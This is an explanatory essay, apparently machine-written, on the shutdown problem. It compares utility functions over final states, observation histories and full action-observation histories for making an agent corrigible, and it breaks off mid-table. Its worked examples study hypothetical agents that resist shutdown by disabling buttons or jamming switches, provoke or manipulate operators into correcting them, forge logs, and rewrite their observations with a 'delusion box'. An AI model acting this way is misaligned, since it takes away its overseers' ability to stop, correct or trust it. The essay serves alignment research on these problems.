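# Can a utility function over action-observation histories make an agent corrigible or indifferent to shutdown?

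## Background: histories, states and what a correctable agent must do

A corrigible agent lets its operators shut it down or modify it, and neither provokes the intervention nor manipulates the people who decide on it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion for artificial agents, along with a small test case called the shutdown problem. The problem is to find a goal under which an agent works competently at a task and still stops when someone presses a button.

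An agent will usually achieve more of its goals if it stays on than if it is switched off, so it has an instrumental incentive to resist shutdown, that is, a reason that derives from its other goals, even if it has no wish to survive. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips and resists being switched off because it predicts fewer paperclips afterwards. Adding a shutdown routine to its code is not a lasting fix, because the machine has a reason to delete the routine if it can rewrite that code and its goal still concerns only paperclips.

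For this reason, much of the literature focuses on the goal itself, expressed as a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each way things might go. It matters a good deal whether "a way things might go" means the state of the world at the end, what the agent observed, or everything the agent did and observed.

### The loop between agent and environment

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard model. At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set and the environment returns an observation. The record of actions and observations up to a given step is the history so far, and the record of the whole run is the full history. A policy specifies the agent's action after each possible history so far. The agent's beliefs give a probability to each possible next observation,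 given the history so far and the latest action.

A policy π and the agent's beliefs together fix a probability for every full history h. The expected utility of the policy is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

E[u | π] = Σ P(h | π) · u(h), summed over all full histories h.

An optimal policy is one for which no other policy has a higher expected utility.

Soares and colleagues use the shortest version of this loop in which the shutdown problem can arise. The agent takes an action a₁, makes one observation o, which shows whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a last action a₂. Its utility is a number U(a₁, o, a₂). We can find the agent's behaviour by working backwards. For each pair of a₁ and o, the agent will choose the a₂ with the highest utility. It therefore chooses the a₁ with the highest expected utility given those later choices. The problem arises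 in the choice of a₁, because a₁ can change the probability that someone presses the button.

### What a utility function can take as its input

A robot has a job to do at a workbench, with its camera pointed at the bench and a shutdown button on the wall behind it. In run A, it puts a steel cap over the button, does the job, and removes the cap. In run B, it waits, does the job, and waits again. Nobody tries to press the button in either run. The camera shows the same three pictures in both runs, and both end with the job done and the button uncovered.

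| Kind of utility | Depends on | Can it rank B above A? |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state utility | the state of the world at the end of the run | No: the final states are identical |
| Observation-history utility | the sequence of observations | No: the pictures are identical |
| Summed reward | a reward for each step, set by the current state and action, then added up | Yes: the act of capping can carry a negative reward |
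| Full-history utility | every action and observation, in order | Yes |

Another weakness of observation-history utilities is that an agent can sometimes manipulate its own observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recounts an argument by Ring and Orseau about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, and honest work would yield an average utility of r. Using the box has an expected utility of at least p, while declining it has an expected utility of at most r·p + (1 − p). If p = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the agent uses the box, because it expects at least 0.9 with it and at most 0.64 without it. Hibbard notes that the argument is not a complete proof, but the same worry applies to the shutdown button. An agent that values only a record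 without presses does as well by blocking the button's signal as by giving nobody a reason to press it.

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from a model of the world, which the agent infers from its actions and observations together. The same approach lets a full-history utility stand in for a final-state utility, even though a history contains only evidence about the state of the world. If the history makes it 80% probable that the job is done, and a finished job is worth 10, the full-history utility can assign 8. It can also depend on things that a final-state utility leaves out.

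The limits of summed reward are harder to spot. Suppose the robot's operators allow it to cap the button, perhaps for cleaning, as long as it rings a bell first. They want to assign −5 to a run in which it caps the button without ringing, and 0 to the other three combinations (ring and cap, ring and leave, stay silent and leave). Suppose too that the bell leaves no trace in the state of the world, so the reward for the second step can't depend on whether the bell rang. Summed reward adds a number for the first step to a number for the second, so "ring and cap" plus "silent and leave" must equal "ring and leave" plus "silent and cap", because both sides add up the same four rewards. But the operators want the first pair to total 0 and the second to total −5. No choice of rewards can satisfy this, whereas a full-history utility can assign each of the four values directly.

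This bears on Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", a long-standing claim in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. The hypothesis is that all goals can be understood as maximising an expected sum of rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examined it for Markov rewards, which ignore everything before the current step, and showed that for each of three ways of specifying a task, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Enlarging the state to include a memory of the bell, or of anything else that matters, avoids this problem. If the state includes the whole history, summed reward is as expressive as a full-history utility, so the distinction matters only when the state leaves something out.

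A run can also end early, so a designer has to decide what a shortened history is worth. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, address this question when they extend AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises summed reward in any computable environment, to utilities over whole histories. With summed reward, nothing is added after the run ends. In one of their examples, an agent can earn a reward of 1 per step safely, or try for 2 per step with an even chance each time that the run ends before the reward arrives. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. The agent avoids the ending because its rewards are positive. Wyeth and Hutter also cite earlier work on agents with only negative rewards, which behave suicidally because an ending stops further negative reward. Shutdown raises the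 same problem, and whether an agent seeks or avoids it should not depend on the sign of an arbitrary reward scale.

### The demands on a corrigible agent

Soares and colleagues describe corrigibility broadly at first. A corrigible agent tolerates and preferably assists correction, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. For the shutdown problem they turn this into five requirements on the utility function:

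1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. It builds subagents and successors only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too. (A successor is an agent that the first agent builds, or turns itself into by self-modification.)
5. In all other respects it pursues the task that the programmers gave it.

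The last requirement keeps the problem from being trivial, since an agent that never does anything meets the others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the third requirement, the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. The paper compares the 2015 list with a shorter one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which asks that the agent shut down when the button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad's objection seems right about an agent that has found a fault in itself and reports it. Soares and colleagues were concerned with an agent that gets more utility from being shut down than from working. If it cannot reach the button, it may deliberately do harm until the programmers press it. Their requirement, as worded, concerns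 incentives of this kind and is compatible with a duty to report faults.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, focus on an agent's behaviour instead of its incentives. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it, which might talk her out of leaving or open a new window after she closes the old one. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. First, the system and all its subagents stop whenever the human requests it. Second, the human is "vigilant", meaning she requests shutdown whenever she would expect to do better by it. Third, stopping the system leaves her, in expectation, no worse off than a neutral baseline, which rules out an agent that protects itself by becoming indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy never has negative expected utility for the human. They concede that it leaves room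 for some manipulation. For example, the agent might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power. The definition is easier to test than one about motives, since nobody has to look inside the agent. But it depends on the human's own utility, and a designer who could write that down correctly would have less need for a shutdown mechanism.

### Why indifference is not enough

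An agent is indifferent here if it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to influence whether anyone does. Indifference meets, or nearly meets, the second and third requirements, and researchers have often aimed for it as the most tractable part of corrigibility.

But an agent with no reason to resist shutdown may also have no reason to keep its shutdown button working. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 whether it continues or stops, and it notices that the wire to its button has come loose. Repairing the wire would lower its expected utility to 9.9, so it leaves the wire loose. Now suppose the wire is intact but runs across the workspace, and pulling it out would save effort worth 0.1. The agent pulls it out, even though it has no preference against shutdown, because its calculation gives no value to a working button.

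Carey and Everitt note that indifference does not require an agent to preserve equipment that matters only during a shutdown, to make sure that the instructions it receives are correct, or to avoid creating subagents that refuse to stop. These gaps fall mainly under the fourth requirement and the broader wish for an agent that repairs its safety measures.

### The button example

A small numerical case shows how the second and third requirements conflict. An agent has a task with a payoff of 10 if it finishes and 0 if a press stops it. Before starting work, it chooses one of three actions. It can leave the button alone, in which case the operators press it with probability 0.3. It can disable the button, which makes a press impossible, or provoke the operators, which raises the probability of a press to 0.9. Disabling or provoking reduces the agent's payoff by 1, whether or not a press follows.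 Thornley's formal model, as Thorstad presents it, has the same structure, in which an agent can leave a button alone, try to prevent its pressing, or press it.

| First action | Probability of a press | Cost | Expected utility if being stopped is worth 0 | Expected utility if being stopped is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 · 10 = **7** | 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 20 = **13** |
| Disable | 0 | 1 | 10 − 1 = **9** | 10 − 1 = **9** |
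| Provoke | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 · 10 − 1 = **0** | 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 20 − 1 = **18** |

With the original values, the agent disables the button. Giving it a reward of 20 for being stopped removes this resistance, since leaving the button alone is now worth 13 and disabling it only 9. But provoking a press is worth 18, so the agent will use resources to get itself shut down.

Soares and colleagues prove the general version in two theorems. If a manipulative action loses some utility and lowers the probability of a press, there is a threshold for the shutdown reward below which the agent prefers that action to leaving things alone. If a manipulative action raises the probability of a press, there is a threshold above which the agent prefers it. In the button example, their formula gives a lower threshold of 9 − 1 × 0.7/0.3, or about 6.67. Here 9 is the utility of disabling the button, 1 is the utility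 lost by disabling it, 0.7 is the chance of no press under "leave", and 0.3 is the amount by which disabling raises that chance. The upper threshold is the shutdown reward r at which "leave" (7 + 0.3r) and "provoke" (0.9r) have equal expected utility, which is about 11.67.

A range of rewards, including 10, therefore makes this agent leave its button alone. The range exists only because tampering lowers the agent's utility. If disabling the button or provoking a press subtracted 0.1 instead of 1, the range would shrink to between 9.67 and 10.17. If they subtracted nothing, only a reward of exactly 10 would work, and the agent would merely be indifferent. The range also depends on the task's value. If the task turns out to be worth 30, the reward has to lie between about 26.67 and 31.67, and an agent with a reward fixed at 10 goes back to disabling its button. Soares and colleagues make the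 same point with an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. They also examine a variant of a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors. This variant adds a compensating term to the utility after a press, calculated separately for each first action, but they find that it does not meet all five requirements.

In both versions of the example, the utility depends on how the run ended and on the agent's first action only in that disabling the button subtracts 1. Disabling the button is therefore no worse than any other action that lowers utility by the same amount. Thornley's model makes a stronger assumption of this kind, that the agent cares only about what resulted from its treatment of the button and not about the treatment itself. Thorstad observes that some natural replies deny this assumption, and the 2015 framework does not require it. A commenter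 on the forum essay *consequentialism and corrigibility* pointed out that the triples (a₁, o, a₂) are complete histories of a three-step run, and that preferences over future states alone may be a simplification from thought experiments. A designer can assign low utility to every history in which the agent tampers with its button, or specify a goal about the whole run, such as the operators staying in control throughout. Does letting the utility depend on the whole history remove the dilemma of the button example, and what are the drawbacks?

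## Why a utility over final states cannot make an agent open to every correction

The simplest goal a designer can write depends only on the final state of a run. In 2021, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked how far such a goal can make an agent correctable, using an environment small enough to check by hand. He returned to the same environment in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. He studies policy modification, which includes shutdown. The operators want to replace the agent's policy, and the agent should let them, whichever new policy they pick.

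### Three locations and a way out

The environment has three locations, A, B and C. The agent starts at B, and the run lasts ten steps. The only reward comes at the last step and depends on the agent's state at that step, so it is a final-state utility.

At the first step the agent can move left, move right, stay put or choose "disable". If it chooses "disable", the operators can never correct it, and it moves freely among the three locations until the end. If it does anything else, the operators install a new policy that heads for A, and the agent ends at A regardless of its old policy. Turner assumes that the agent knows this and plans accordingly, which avoids the hard question of how an agent should reason about changes to itself.

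He defines two grades of corrigibility. An agent is weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies does not begin with "disable", and strictly corrigible if none of them begins with "disable". The two grades differ when accepting the correction and disabling it are equally good for the agent. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth 3, and the operators are about to correct the agent towards A. The agent gets 10 whether it accepts the correction or disables it and walks to A by itself. It is therefore weakly but not strictly corrigible, because it has no reason to leave the correction mechanism alone.

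### Where the fractions come from

Turner first counts how many utility functions make the agent accept the correction towards A. If the utility can depend on whether the operators corrected the agent, the run has four possible endings: A after a correction, and A, B or C after "disable". The agent is strictly corrigible only if the corrected ending is worth more than each of the other three. There are 24 ways to assign four different numbers, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, to the endings, and the corrected ending gets the 10 in 6 of them, or 1/4. If the highest number occurs twice, no ending is worth more than all the others, so 1/4 is an upper limit. With n locations, the limit is 1/(n + 1).

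If the utility depends only on location, "disable" always gives the agent the highest of the three values, while accepting gives it the value of A. Accepting is optimal only if A is the best location, which holds in a third of the orders, and even then the agent is only weakly corrigible. With n locations, the fraction is 1/n. Turner states this limit for every utility function, but it holds only when there is a single best location. With the values 10, 10 and 3, A is tied for best in two thirds of the orders, and with three equal values, A is tied for best in all of them.

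Both fractions follow from a general theorem by Turner. If one set of options contains n separate copies of another set, the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations of any utility function. More locations therefore make acceptance rarer. With 99 locations, at most 1% of the permutations make an agent strictly corrigible.

The fractions count functions, but a designer could choose a function that ranks the corrected ending highest instead of drawing one at random. Turner points out in a later edit that this would help little, because if the agent accepts a correction towards A, then A was already optimal for it. But the operators want to be able to correct the agent because they may change their minds about where it should go.

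The count also assumes that the operators' choice of correction does not depend on what the agent does. If they instead correct it towards wherever it stands after its first move, an agent that values A at 10 moves left to A, the operators fix it there, and it gets its 10 without ever touching "disable". It looks perfectly corrigible, but its own move determined the correction. Turner notes that as the correction varies more with the state of the world, the agent has less reason to avoid correction and more reason to steer it.

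### The argument against openness to every correction

Operators who may change their minds need an agent that is open to corrections towards A, B and C alike. Turner's argument that no useful final-state utility can provide this has four premises:

1. The agent follows a policy that is optimal for its utility function.
2. The utility depends only on the final state.
3. The agent should accept every correction the operators might make, and should not bring one about itself.
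4. The utility of each final state stays the same when the environment changes.

Suppose that a location is worth the same with or without a correction. The agent accepts a correction towards A only if A is worth at least as much as B and C, and the same condition applies to B and C. To accept every correction, the agent must therefore assign all three equal utility. Even then, it can't be strictly corrigible, because it could always disable the correction and walk to the same location. An agent with constant utility also has no task, since every policy is optimal for it, including those that begin by disabling the correction.

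Now suppose that the worst corrected state is worth more than the best uncorrected one. This agent is strictly corrigible to all three corrections. But it will provoke the operators into correcting it if it can and they would otherwise leave it alone.

| Utility of the final state | Operators correct towards C unless the agent disables | Operators correct towards C only if the agent provokes them |
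|---|---|---|
| A 10, B 6, C 3 | Disables (10 against 3) | Leaves them alone (10 against 3) |
| 5 everywhere | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| A 10, B 6, C 3, plus 10 after a correction | Accepts (13 against 10) | Provokes them (13 against 10) |

The operators want the agent to accept correction in the first environment and show restraint in the second. So a corrected agent at C would have to rank above an uncorrected agent at A in one environment and below it in the other. The argument relies mainly on the fourth premise, which rules this out because a ranking of final states does not depend on how the environment connects them.

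Turner states the conclusion using the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under this theorem, if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, they amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. When the lotteries are over final states, the preferences of an agent that is strictly open to every correction, but has no urge to seek one, are incoherent because they violate at least one of the axioms.

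One reader objected that the second environment also contains states in which the operators have not corrected the agent but still could. A designer can assign these states a utility of 10, 6 or 3 depending on location, every corrected state 10, and every state after "disable" 0. The agent then accepts any correction, gains nothing by provoking one, and still has a task. Turner replied that provoking a correction is still one of the agent's optimal policies, so the agent is not strictly corrigible.

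A small change in the environment can also upset the balance. If a sticking door gives the agent only an even chance of reaching A, and leaves it at B otherwise, staying uncorrected is worth 8 and a correction is worth 10, so the agent provokes a correction. Lowering the value of a correction to 8 would remove that incentive, but the agent would then try to talk the operators out of correcting it when the door works. The button example had the same defect, because a fixed reward for being stopped matched the value of the task only by luck.

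### Beyond one environment

Turner claimed his result for this one environment only. The essay *a simple toy coherence theorem* proves a more general version for deterministic environments in which the agent sees the whole state and only the final state has value. Let V(S, t) be the highest final value the agent can reach from state S at time t. An optimal policy always moves to the reachable next state with the highest V.

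Suppose the agent moves to X from one state when it could have moved to Y, and moves to Y from another state when it could have moved to X. Both moves can be optimal only if X and Y have the same V, and then the final states the agent reaches from X and Y also have equal value. If such reversals link all the final states in a chain, every final state has the same value. An agent that goes wherever its operators direct it makes these reversals, as long as the final state contains no record of their instruction.

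Relaxing the first premise doesn't help much. If each choice may fall short of the optimum by 0.1, the values of X and Y can differ by at most 0.1. Uncertainty about the current state is a more serious limit, and the essay concedes that its proof does not hold in that case.

In an example from the discussion of Turner's argument, a hallway has a switch, and the agent should walk to the right end when the switch is set to R and to the left end when it is set to L. The operators set it to R, change it to L after a minute, and change it back a minute later. The agent passes the middle of the hallway three times, heading right, then left, then right again. A utility that depends only on where the agent ends up can favour one end or the other, but it cannot explain why the agent walks in both directions. Learning doesn't explain the reversals either, because the example still works if the agent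 knew from the start what the operators would do.

An agent that rewrites its utility function at every flip of the switch could behave this way, but then no single function governs the whole run. The designer could instead include the switch in the state and assign a utility of 10 to finishing at the end the switch indicates. The agent then has a reason to control the switch. Suppose it is two steps from the right end and eight from the left, with four steps remaining, and an operator tries to change the switch from R to L. If the agent can jam the switch in time and still walk two steps, it gets 10, whereas letting the operator proceed gets it nothing because the left end is too far away.

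A pass-or-fail test also misses differences of degree, since an agent that operators can redirect only to A is less correctable than one they can redirect anywhere. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, Turner therefore proposes measuring corrigibility as the maximum mutual information between the human's policy now and the agent's policy at a later time. Roughly, this is how much the human's choices can determine the agent's later policy. If the human can install any one of three policies, the measure is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the agent ends up with the same policy whatever the human does, the measure is 0.

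Turner applies the measure to an agent and a human choosing the colour of a room. Almost every utility function over states in this example has an optimal policy that forces one colour, and such a policy scores close to the minimum. He does not recommend the measure as a goal for an agent. An agent that installed the opposite of every requested policy could score well on it. A commenter also noted that a choice among 10⁵⁰ bad policies would score higher than a choice among 10³⁰ good ones.

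### What the proof leaves out

Koen Holtman, who has published his own designs for corrigible agents, objected to the second premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome, and Turner's proof holds if the outcome is the state after the last step but fails if it is the whole trajectory. Holtman concluded that designers who want a utility function to produce corrigibility will often have to score the trajectory, perhaps including particular actions. He thought this unsurprising, because people who value corrigibility are ranking the methods an agent uses to reach an end state rather than the end states themselves.

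Turner had considered two ways of widening what the utility function scores. He argued that one of them, scoring the last action along with the last state, does not help because the same analysis applies. This seems right, because by the tenth step the choice of "disable" is nine steps in the past.

He was less certain about summed reward. He saw no general reason to expect it to help, but conceded that it would let a designer penalise "disable" wherever it occurs, while keeping each location worth the same with or without a correction. In the table's first environment, a penalty of 8 leaves the agent with 10 − 8 = 2 if it disables and 3 if it accepts, so it accepts, as the operators wanted. In the second, it still prefers 10 to 3 and leaves the operators alone, which is also what they wanted.

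Turner called such a penalty a "hacky prohibition", and Holtman replied that the proof is a reason to think prohibitions of this kind may be necessary. Holtman is right about the scope of the proof, as the numbers show. Turner's complaint is stronger against the penalty as a general remedy, because the penalty covers only one named action and an agent can hide from its operators without incurring it. Scoring every history that contains "disable" at zero leaves the same gap. Turner was more interested in attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing what it could achieve compared with doing nothing, because its scores vary with the environment and so don't satisfy the fourth premise.

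In May 2023 Turner added a note to his argument, calling it technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, his essay on the theorem behind the fractions, has a nearly identical note. He argues that real policies are not optimal, and that a reward function is usually a signal for updating a system's network and is not the trained system's goal. The fractions therefore don't indicate how often training will produce a system that resists correction. The note does not affect the impossibility argument, which is conditional on an agent that does maximise a final-state utility.

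### A final state with a logbook in it

The argument also depends on different routes leading to the same final state, as the robot's runs with and without a cap over its button do. Similarly, an agent could manipulate the operators into a correction they were about to make anyway, then erase their memory of the manipulation.

But suppose the room contains an unalterable log of every action and observation. The honest and manipulative runs now end in different states because their logs differ, so a final-state utility can assign 10 to the honest run's final state and 0 to the other. More generally, if h(s) is the history recorded in final state s, a designer can turn any full-history utility u into a final-state utility U(s) = u(h(s)) with the same optimal policies. Turner's distinction between corrected and uncorrected states is equivalent to a log that records only whether the operators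 corrected the agent. Unlike a complete log, it omits whether the agent provoked them, so a utility that favours corrected states cannot discourage provocation.

The essay *Utility versus Reward function* proves a related equivalence, for runs of fixed length, between utilities over possible worlds and rewards that may depend on the whole history so far. Each world includes the agent's complete history by definition, so a world's utility can be the sum of the rewards along that history. To convert utilities into rewards, each history is assigned the expected utility of the worlds that share it, just as an 80% chance of a finished job worth 10 counted as 8.

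Real logbooks are easier to alter. Suppose the agent disables the correction, walks to A, and tries to rewrite the log, succeeding with probability p. A is worth 10 if the log doesn't show "disable" and 0 if it does, while accepting a correction towards C is worth 3. Disabling the correction and attempting the forgery has an expected utility of 10p, so the agent does this whenever p is above 0.3. Under a full-history utility that assigns 0 to every run containing "disable", forgery gains nothing even if it always succeeds, because the utility depends on what the agent actually did.

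Readers of *Utility versus Reward function* discussed a similar worry. An agent might reach a better world by terrible means, such as killing everyone and replacing them with happier people, and then erase its memory of this. One reply was that erasing the memory works only if the agent maximises its belief about its utility. Another was that the utility can depend on the world's actual history rather than the agent's memory of it.

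An agent can also satisfy a goal about the end of a run while defeating its purpose without forging anything. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes contrasts the goal that humans remain in control with the goal that they ultimately end up in control. An agent could achieve the latter by disempowering everyone now and handing power back much later. He therefore argues that no ranking of later states can express the goal that humans remain in control.

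If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact final state of every particle determines everything that came before, so it serves as a log that nobody can forge. A utility over final states could then express a preference for never telling a lie, but only as an immensely long condition on the positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050, which no designer could write down and no agent could check. As far as anyone can measure, different histories can still lead to the same final state. Where a log is complete and unforgeable, however, each history has its own final state, so any behaviour, corrigible or not, is optimal for some utility over final states.

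## Why a utility over full histories can fit any behaviour, and what that shows

A utility function over full histories can favour any behaviour, because its input is the complete log of the agent's actions and observations. A utility function over final states can do this only if the final state contains a perfect copy of that log. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point in 2018 against a common argument that advanced AI systems will be dangerous. According to that argument, a sufficiently intelligent agent will look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah answered that every agent maximises the expected value of some utility function, however it behaves, so describing an agent this way doesn't help us identify which agents are dangerous.

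### The construction

Take any deterministic policy π, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance. For a full history h, let aₜ be the action at step t and let h₍<t₎ be everything before it. Define

u(h) = 1 if aₜ = π(h₍<t₎) at every step t, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π takes the prescribed action whatever it observes, so every full history it can produce has a utility of 1, and its expected utility is 1. No full history has a higher utility, so π is optimal. A policy that departs from π with probability q has an expected utility of 1 − q. The other optimal policies are therefore those that differ from π only after histories that never occur.

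The proof doesn't use the environment's probabilities, so the same u makes π optimal in every environment with the same actions and observations. No useful final-state utility could do this in Turner's correction environment.

In the button example, the construction provides one utility for the corrigible policy "leave the button alone, work if nobody presses it, stop if somebody does" and another for the hostile policy "disable the button, then work".

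| Full history | Utility fitted to the corrigible policy | Utility fitted to the hostile policy |
|---|---|---|
| leave, no press, work | 1 | 0 |
| leave, press, stop | 1 | 0 |
| disable, no press, work | 0 | 1 |
| any other | 0 | 0 |

With the first utility, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 1 = 1, while disabling it or provoking a press is worth 0. The task's payoff of 10 no longer enters the calculation, so changing it can't give the robot a reason to disable the button or provoke a press, as it did with a fixed reward for being stopped. With the second utility, disabling the button is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. There is also a utility that fits a robot that leaves its button alone on weekdays and disables it on Sundays.

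Shah's version gives the agent a point for each step at which it takes the prescribed action, instead of a single 1 for the whole run. A commenter pointed out that an agent might then depart from the policy once to collect more points later. Suppose a run would last ten steps, but someone pressing the shutdown button will end it after three. An obedient agent earns 3 points. An agent that disables the button at the first step loses that step's point but follows the policy for the remaining nine and earns 9, so a utility designed to fit a corrigible policy makes the agent resist shutdown. Shah replied that he had assumed runs that never end, where either version works. If runs can end early, the agent has to lose all later points after its first departure, as it does under u.

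The construction also needs a deterministic policy. If a policy chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, its expected utility is the average of the two actions' expected utilities, so always taking the better action does at least as well. A utility function can therefore make the agent indifferent between tossing the coin and always taking one of the actions, but it can't make the toss strictly best.

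### What the designer has to know beforehand

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it. They hope this will remove a list of unwanted incentives, including an agent's incentives to switch itself off or to prevent others from switching it off. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they use a construction similar to the one above. They take the set H of all histories in which the agent behaves as it should, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. They conclude that any optimal policy stays inside H.

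A set of acceptable histories is more useful than a single policy, because it lets the agent find its own way of doing the job. But the proof needs a slightly stronger condition than the stated one. There must be a policy that stays inside H whatever the environment does, and H can contain histories without there being such a policy. For example, if H contains only histories in which the robot finishes its work, and a power cut can stop the work, no policy is certain to stay inside H.

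The larger difficulty is writing H down. Suppose a designer lets H be every run in which the agent finishes the job and hurts nobody, and gives those runs a utility of 1. In the button example, leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 and disabling it is worth 1, so the agent disables it. To prevent this, the designer has to count stopped runs as successes and exclude every run in which the agent disables the button, talks an operator out of pressing it, or avoids being stopped by any other method it might find. Leike and colleagues raise the practical questions of whether a learned model could represent such a reward, whether a reasonable amount of feedback would be enough to learn it, whether it would generalise correctly, and whether the trained agent would then stay close enough to H.

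Shah's utility is even harder to write down, because it requires the complete policy. For a run of 50 steps with one yes-or-no observation after each action, the policy must specify an action for about 10¹⁵ partial histories. A designer who had that policy could install it as the agent's program, without a utility function. One reader of Shah's argument had been calling this kind of function the "Texas sharpshooter" utility, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole.

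So a full-history utility function that makes an agent corrigible certainly exists, but its existence alone is of little use. A useful one would have to be short enough to write without knowing the policy in advance, and corrigible behaviour would have to be optimal under it.

### The pizza trader

Shah was arguing against coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose choices fit no consistent utility function will do worse, by its own standards, than it could have done. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the usual reference for them and gives an example about pizza. A man prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, he pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, a second penny to swap that for onion, and a third to swap that for mushroom. He then has mushroom again and is three cents poorer.

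He has lost something only if he cares about his money and the slice he ends up with. Suppose his utility is 1 for a history in which he makes all three trades and 0 for any other. Then he has spent three cents to get what he wanted, and a friend who stopped him after the second trade would have made him worse off. The trades would also make sense if his tastes changed during the day, so that he liked pineapple best at noon, onion at one o'clock and mushroom at two.

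An older philosophy paper that Shah came across later discusses this problem in terms of "fine individuation", the practice of treating two options as different whenever anything about their circumstances differs. With options divided that finely, no behaviour could reveal circular preferences, because the mushroom slice at the end is never the same option as the one at the start. The paper's remedy is to ask the man whether he sees the slices as different. If he says they are the same whatever came before them, his preferences are inconsistent after all. An artificial agent's trades can't settle the matter either, so we would have to look at what its designers wrote or what its training produced.

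The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves this open because, as Holtman noted, it does not specify what counts as an outcome. Without uncertainty, the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking. Shah describes the utility function as a compact summary of choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if the choices are consistent, one ranked list of the ten gives the choice for every pair. He accepts that his claim is limited, because the theorem would have real content if we knew what an agent would choose in every situation we could put it in, not just what it does in one run. For example, an agent that would choose full history A over B, B over C and C over A maximises no utility function, however finely we describe those histories.

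Other participants mostly accepted the logic and disputed its importance. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces it to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. It calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds Shah broadly correct on a question more complex than he had made it, although its author later lost confidence in the definitions used there. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that the pizza story is not a theorem at all. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs no substantive assumptions for its proof, whereas an argument from lost pennies does, and those assumptions may be false. (One of them concerns agents whose preferences have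 gaps.)

Yudkowsky replies that the objection misses how the argument works. Training that grades later results penalizes strategies that go in circles, and so does natural selection, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An agent with an overwhelming preference for circular trades is possible in theory, but such training would eliminate it.

Another commenter divided the case for danger into two steps: the agent cares about outcomes, for whatever reason, and a very competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist interference. Coherence arguments belong to the second step, and Yudkowsky's remark about training supplies the first. To show that the first step needs its own argument, the commenter imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care how much pretend money they end up with but love to make the prices spell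 out funny numbers. Their market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. A critic answered that these teenagers would soon run out of money, and that anyone who traded for profit would then dominate the market. This reply works for markets, because traders who waste money lose it. An agent on its own, or one whose trainers reward it for how it does its work, need not face the same pressure.

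AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* takes a middle position, that agents are under pressure to become goal-directed even if there is no proof that they will. One of Shah's readers suggested that this pressure might work inside a single agent, because a part that pursues a goal has a reason to remove whatever gets in its way. The agent may then become more single-minded over time.

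The two positions on the shutdown button are compatible. Shah can conclude that coherence alone gives an agent no reason to resist shutdown, since obeying the button is as coherent as anything else, while Yudkowsky can conclude that an agent that cares only about finished work, and is competent at getting it, will disable the button for 9 instead of leaving it alone for 7. Which conclusion applies to a given agent depends on what its utility function takes as input, which no coherence theorem determines. *A simple toy coherence theorem* reaches a firmer result because it assumes that only the final state has value.

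### Counting utility functions instead of choosing one

Even if every behaviour fits some utility function over full histories, most of these functions might still favour survival. Turner examined this with an agent that looks at a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control of the image until the end. He compared how often each first move is optimal when utility depends on observation histories, on full histories, or on states.

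The comparison also works in a case small enough to count by hand. The agent first chooses "die" or "live", and then presses one of two keys, twice. After each press, the screen shows the key if the agent is alive and stays blank if it is dead. We assign a different random number to each outcome that the utility function can distinguish, and the agent acts to reach the outcome with the highest number.

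| What receives a random utility | Number available after "die" | Number available after "live" | Chance that dying is best | The same chance with ten key presses |
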